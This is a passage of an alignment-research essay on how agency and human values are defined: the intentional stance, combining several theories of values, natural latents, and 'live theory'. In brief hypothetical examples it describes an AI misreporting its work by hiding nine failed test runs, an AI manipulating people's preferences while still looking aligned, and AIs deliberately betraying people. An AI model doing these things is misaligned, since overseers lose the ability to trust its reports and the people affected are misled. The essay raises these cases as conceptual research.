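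Abel and colleagues suggest that usefulness could guide the choice of frame, an idea they take from Daniel Dennett. His intentional stance is one of three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we might predict that a strip of metal in a thermostat will bend as it cools and close a circuit. From the design stance, we predict that the thermostat will turn the heater on below 20 degrees because its makers built it to do that. From the intentional stance, we say that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is at 18. This adds nothing to the design stance for a thermostat, but for a chess program, "it will try to save its queen" can predict a move that would take far too long to work out from the circuits.

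MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness turns this idea into a score. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) uses a related approach, in which an observer decides to treat a system as if it had a certain goal. The beliefs and norms in the mathematics then depend on the observer as much as on the system, and another observer might attribute different ones.

Dennett argued that agency is a real pattern, not something that exists only for observers who can't do the physics. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as the broker placed an order. In his view, they would still miss the fact that many other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If he is right, people can choose a frame because it is useful and still find a pattern that doesn't depend on them. One such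 pattern is whether an AI system would find another way to reach an outcome when someone blocks the first.

Researchers can report which boundary, variables and possible goals they assumed, rather than simply reporting that a system is goal-directed, so that others can change one assumption and repeat the test. They can do this without deciding whether agency is relative. It takes little effort and protects against lock-in, but only for the assumptions that researchers have noticed.

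### Several theories at once

The essay that described a company run entirely by AI systems opens with a colony of harvester ants. An economist might see a market, in which strong chemical trails act like high prices and attract more workers. A biologist might see a single organism whose ants are like specialized cells. A cognitive scientist might see a system that stores memories in its trails and directs its attention by moving workers. The essay treats each description as a version of the intentional stance suited to the predictions its field needed to make. It proposes tracing how these approaches developed, as biologists trace the descent of species.

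The three descriptions often agree. If someone blocks a trail, all three lead us to expect that the ants will find another route. But the descriptions can also conflict. If a predator attacks the nest, the biologist will expect some workers to die defending it, but someone who models the ants as self-interested traders won't. We could settle that disagreement by watching the ants.

Roman Leventov wants to use several theories of human minds and values, though there may be no such test for these theories. In *For alignment we should simultaneously use multiple theories* (2023), he argues that any model much simpler than a person will leave out some of what that person values, while a model as complex as a person, such as a simulated brain, might itself be able to suffer. He would therefore add theories as an engineer adds safety checks, rather than look for one theory that solves alignment.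 In his example, which uses numbers he calls fictitious, one theory might cover 90% of what matters about human values, a second might raise the total to 95%, and a third to 97%.

Leventov would concentrate on at most five to seven existing theories, chosen partly for their rigor and evidence, and partly because an AI company or influential researcher already uses them. The second criterion could reinforce lock-in, since it favors theories that are already established. He explicitly rejects Adam Shimi's call for far more conceptual approaches. In a companion essay, *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research*, he urges researchers to work in teams that draw on many disciplines instead of developing their own theories of agency in relative isolation.

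The disagreement with Shimi depends largely on whether the existing theories share an error. Leventov thinks a blind spot common to all of them is very unlikely, but his illustration assumes that their blind spots overlap a lot. If two theories each missed 10% independently, both would miss only 1%. In his example, the second theory recovers only half of what the first missed, and the three together still miss 3%.

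Many theories could share a blind spot, such as the assumption that people's preferences exist before the AI does anything. An AI that gradually taught people to prefer whatever was easiest to supply might then look well aligned under all of them. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's warning about research programs that all rely on the same concept applies here. Tracing where the theories came from could help, because comparing two theories with a common origin is less likely to reveal mistakes in either.

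A reader asked Leventov whether two friendly AIs with different accounts of human values might go to war. He replied that if both accounts fitted people well, they would differ only in very obscure cases, such as the thought experiments philosophers design to test ethical theories, or when someone projected them far into the future. Those differences could still matter, because an AI that optimizes hard may seek out unusual cases. In the example by Cross and colleagues, an AI that judged three of four outcomes correctly still chose to crash the trains.

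Averaging the theories doesn't avoid the decision. Suppose three theories score two plans as follows:

| | Theory A | Theory B | Theory C | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Plan 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Plan 1 has the higher average and wins a majority vote, while plan 2 is better if we want to avoid anything that some theory considers terrible. The average also depends on the unit of each utility function, which is arbitrary. Supporters of theory C could multiply its scores by 10 without changing what it recommends, and the averages would then be 10 for plan 1 and 24 for plan 2. Combining theories requires a rule, and this rule is another definition that could be wrong.

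The AI would be safer if it treated disagreement between the theories as a reason to stop and ask people. It would need only the plan each theory ranks highest, not a common unit. People would have to be willing to wait, and the method would not help if every theory ranked the same bad plan highest.

### Concepts that another model must contain

Instead of combining different models, researchers could look for concepts that any good model must contain. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study this with two imaginary agents, Alice and Bob. Each has a model of two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The models make the same predictions about the observations but may explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities in a model that nobody observes directly. Call Alice's latent variable $A$ and Bob's $B$. Alice's is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

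- **Mediation:** once we know $A$, neither observation gives any more information about the other, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid A) = P(X_1 \mid A)\,P(X_2 \mid A)$.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out $A$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

Temperature is a good example. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring any sizable region gives almost exactly the same temperature. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about one region by studying the details of another some distance away.

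Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about translation. Suppose Alice uses a latent variable $A$, Bob uses a latent variable $B$, and both variables satisfy mediation. Then Alice can be certain that $A$ is a function of $B$, whichever such variable Bob uses, if and only if $A$ also satisfies redundancy. If $A$ is a function of $B$, anyone who knows the value of $B$ can work out the value of $A$.

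In the exact case, suppose $A$ satisfies redundancy, so that $A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. The two observations are independent given $B$, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so $B$ determines $A$. In the other direction, Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable, because the two observations are independent given $X_1$. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so she must be able to work out $A$ from $X_1$ alone. The same argument applies to $X_2$.

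For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with both biases equally likely, and someone flips it in two batches of 11. Alice's latent variable is the bias. It satisfies mediation exactly, because once she knows the bias, the first batch doesn't help her predict the second. It also nearly satisfies redundancy, because if she guesses the bias from whichever side came up more often in one batch, she will be wrong only about once in 3,400 batches.

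Bob has never thought about bias, and his latent variable is the complete list of results from the first batch. Alice can still find her concept in his model by counting the heads on his list. But Bob can't recover his list from the bias, so the translation works in only one direction. If both variables were natural latents, each would determine the other.

The theorem also allows for small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the coin's bias can be anything from 0 to 1, and Carol flips the coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, noting which side came up more often in each batch. On average, knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first, since the batches are likely to disagree only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winning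 side.

If researchers could find a natural latent for agency, they would have a direct answer to the lock-in argument, because any later theory that explained the same observations would have to contain the concept, even if its basic terms were completely different. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the conditions for a natural latent to check whether their work is likely to survive a future change of paradigm.

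But the theorem has a frame of its own. Alice and Bob must divide what they see into the same two observations and make the same predictions about them, though their other predictions can differ. Each of their latent variables must also fully explain how the two observations are related. If Alice and Bob used single flips instead of batches, a guess about the bias from one flip would be wrong 10% of the time, so the bias would be far from redundant. Whether a concept passes the test can therefore depend on how people divide up their observations.

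There may also be no natural latent. Suppose the two observations are what a woman does on Monday and on Friday. Her goal of getting to work helps explain why the two days are similar, but so do her habits, her car and the roadworks on her street. Her goal alone might therefore fail mediation, which requires the latent variable to include everything that links the two days. A full description of her circumstances might fail redundancy, which requires that all of the variable can be inferred from either day alone.

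Even when a natural latent exists, people have to decide what to call it. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt's warning that when test scores are correlated, researchers tend to name the common factor "verbal ability" and then treat it as something that exists apart from the scores. Similarly, a variable that links many of a person's choices might satisfy both conditions for a natural latent without being what anyone means by "values".

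### A new definition for each context

The researcher Sahil questions whether a general theory needs a fixed structure. Mathematicians usually generalize by putting a variable in a formula and filling in its value later. Sahil proposes an alternative he calls live theory, in which researchers would share an informal insight and AI systems would turn it into an exact definition for each problem. He suggests that writers could similarly distribute a prompt, from which each reader would get an essay suited to them.

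In *What, if not agency?*, Abram Demski explains that Sahil expects this to help with concepts such as power and deception, whose meaning depends heavily on context. Suppose three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The largest shareholder can win with either of the others, but those two can't win without her. If power means being able to turn a losing group into a winning one, the shareholders with 49 votes and 1 vote have equal power. An economist studying a monopoly might instead define power as how far a company can raise its price above its costs. It's hard to see how changing a number in one formula could produce both definitions. A person who understands the general idea can produce either one, and perhaps an AI system could too.

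Some people are already building tools for this. Adiga's *Live conversational threads* describes one that lets researchers mark an idea in a conversation and turn it into formal definitions suited to particular contexts.

The main objection is that such theories would be hard to check. Demski says Sahil's vision doesn't make sense if the AI systems formalize people's values in a subtly incorrect way. The vision therefore depends on the risk of AI systems deliberately betraying people being mild or arriving later. Sahil expects this because he thinks an AI won't easily come to care about protecting itself, even if it is very capable in other ways. Demski finds this idea intriguing but says it may be the part he is most skeptical about. Even an honest AI could make mistakes, so someone would have to compare each new definition with the informal idea. Shimi found that step easy to neglect even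 with a single formula of his own.

People would also have trouble comparing results. Suppose two laboratories each ask an AI system for a definition of deception that suits their tests. The first definition covers only false statements, while the second also covers true statements that mislead. A model then reports that its program passed a test, without mentioning that it had failed nine times before. The first laboratory finds no deception and the second does. If both publish only a pass or a fail, readers won't know that the laboratories measured different things. And if someone finds a counterexample to one definition, its supporters can ask the AI system for a new one and say the underlying insight was still right. Explicit definitions would then lose one of their main benefits, which is that they can be clearly shown to be wrong.

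*Scaling what used not to scale*, a sympathetic introduction to live theory, acknowledges that a replacement for systematic thinking would have to do a lot. It calls systematic thinking the most successful coordination tool of our civilization, because it allows billions of people to work on problems together. When everyone uses the same definition, one person who finds a fault can correct it for all of them, but if every project has its own definition, few people will criticize each one.

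Researchers could reduce these problems by fixing each definition before they test anything with it, publishing it with the results, and trying all the definitions on a common list of cases. The list would serve as a shared frame, but people could add cases without invalidating any proofs.
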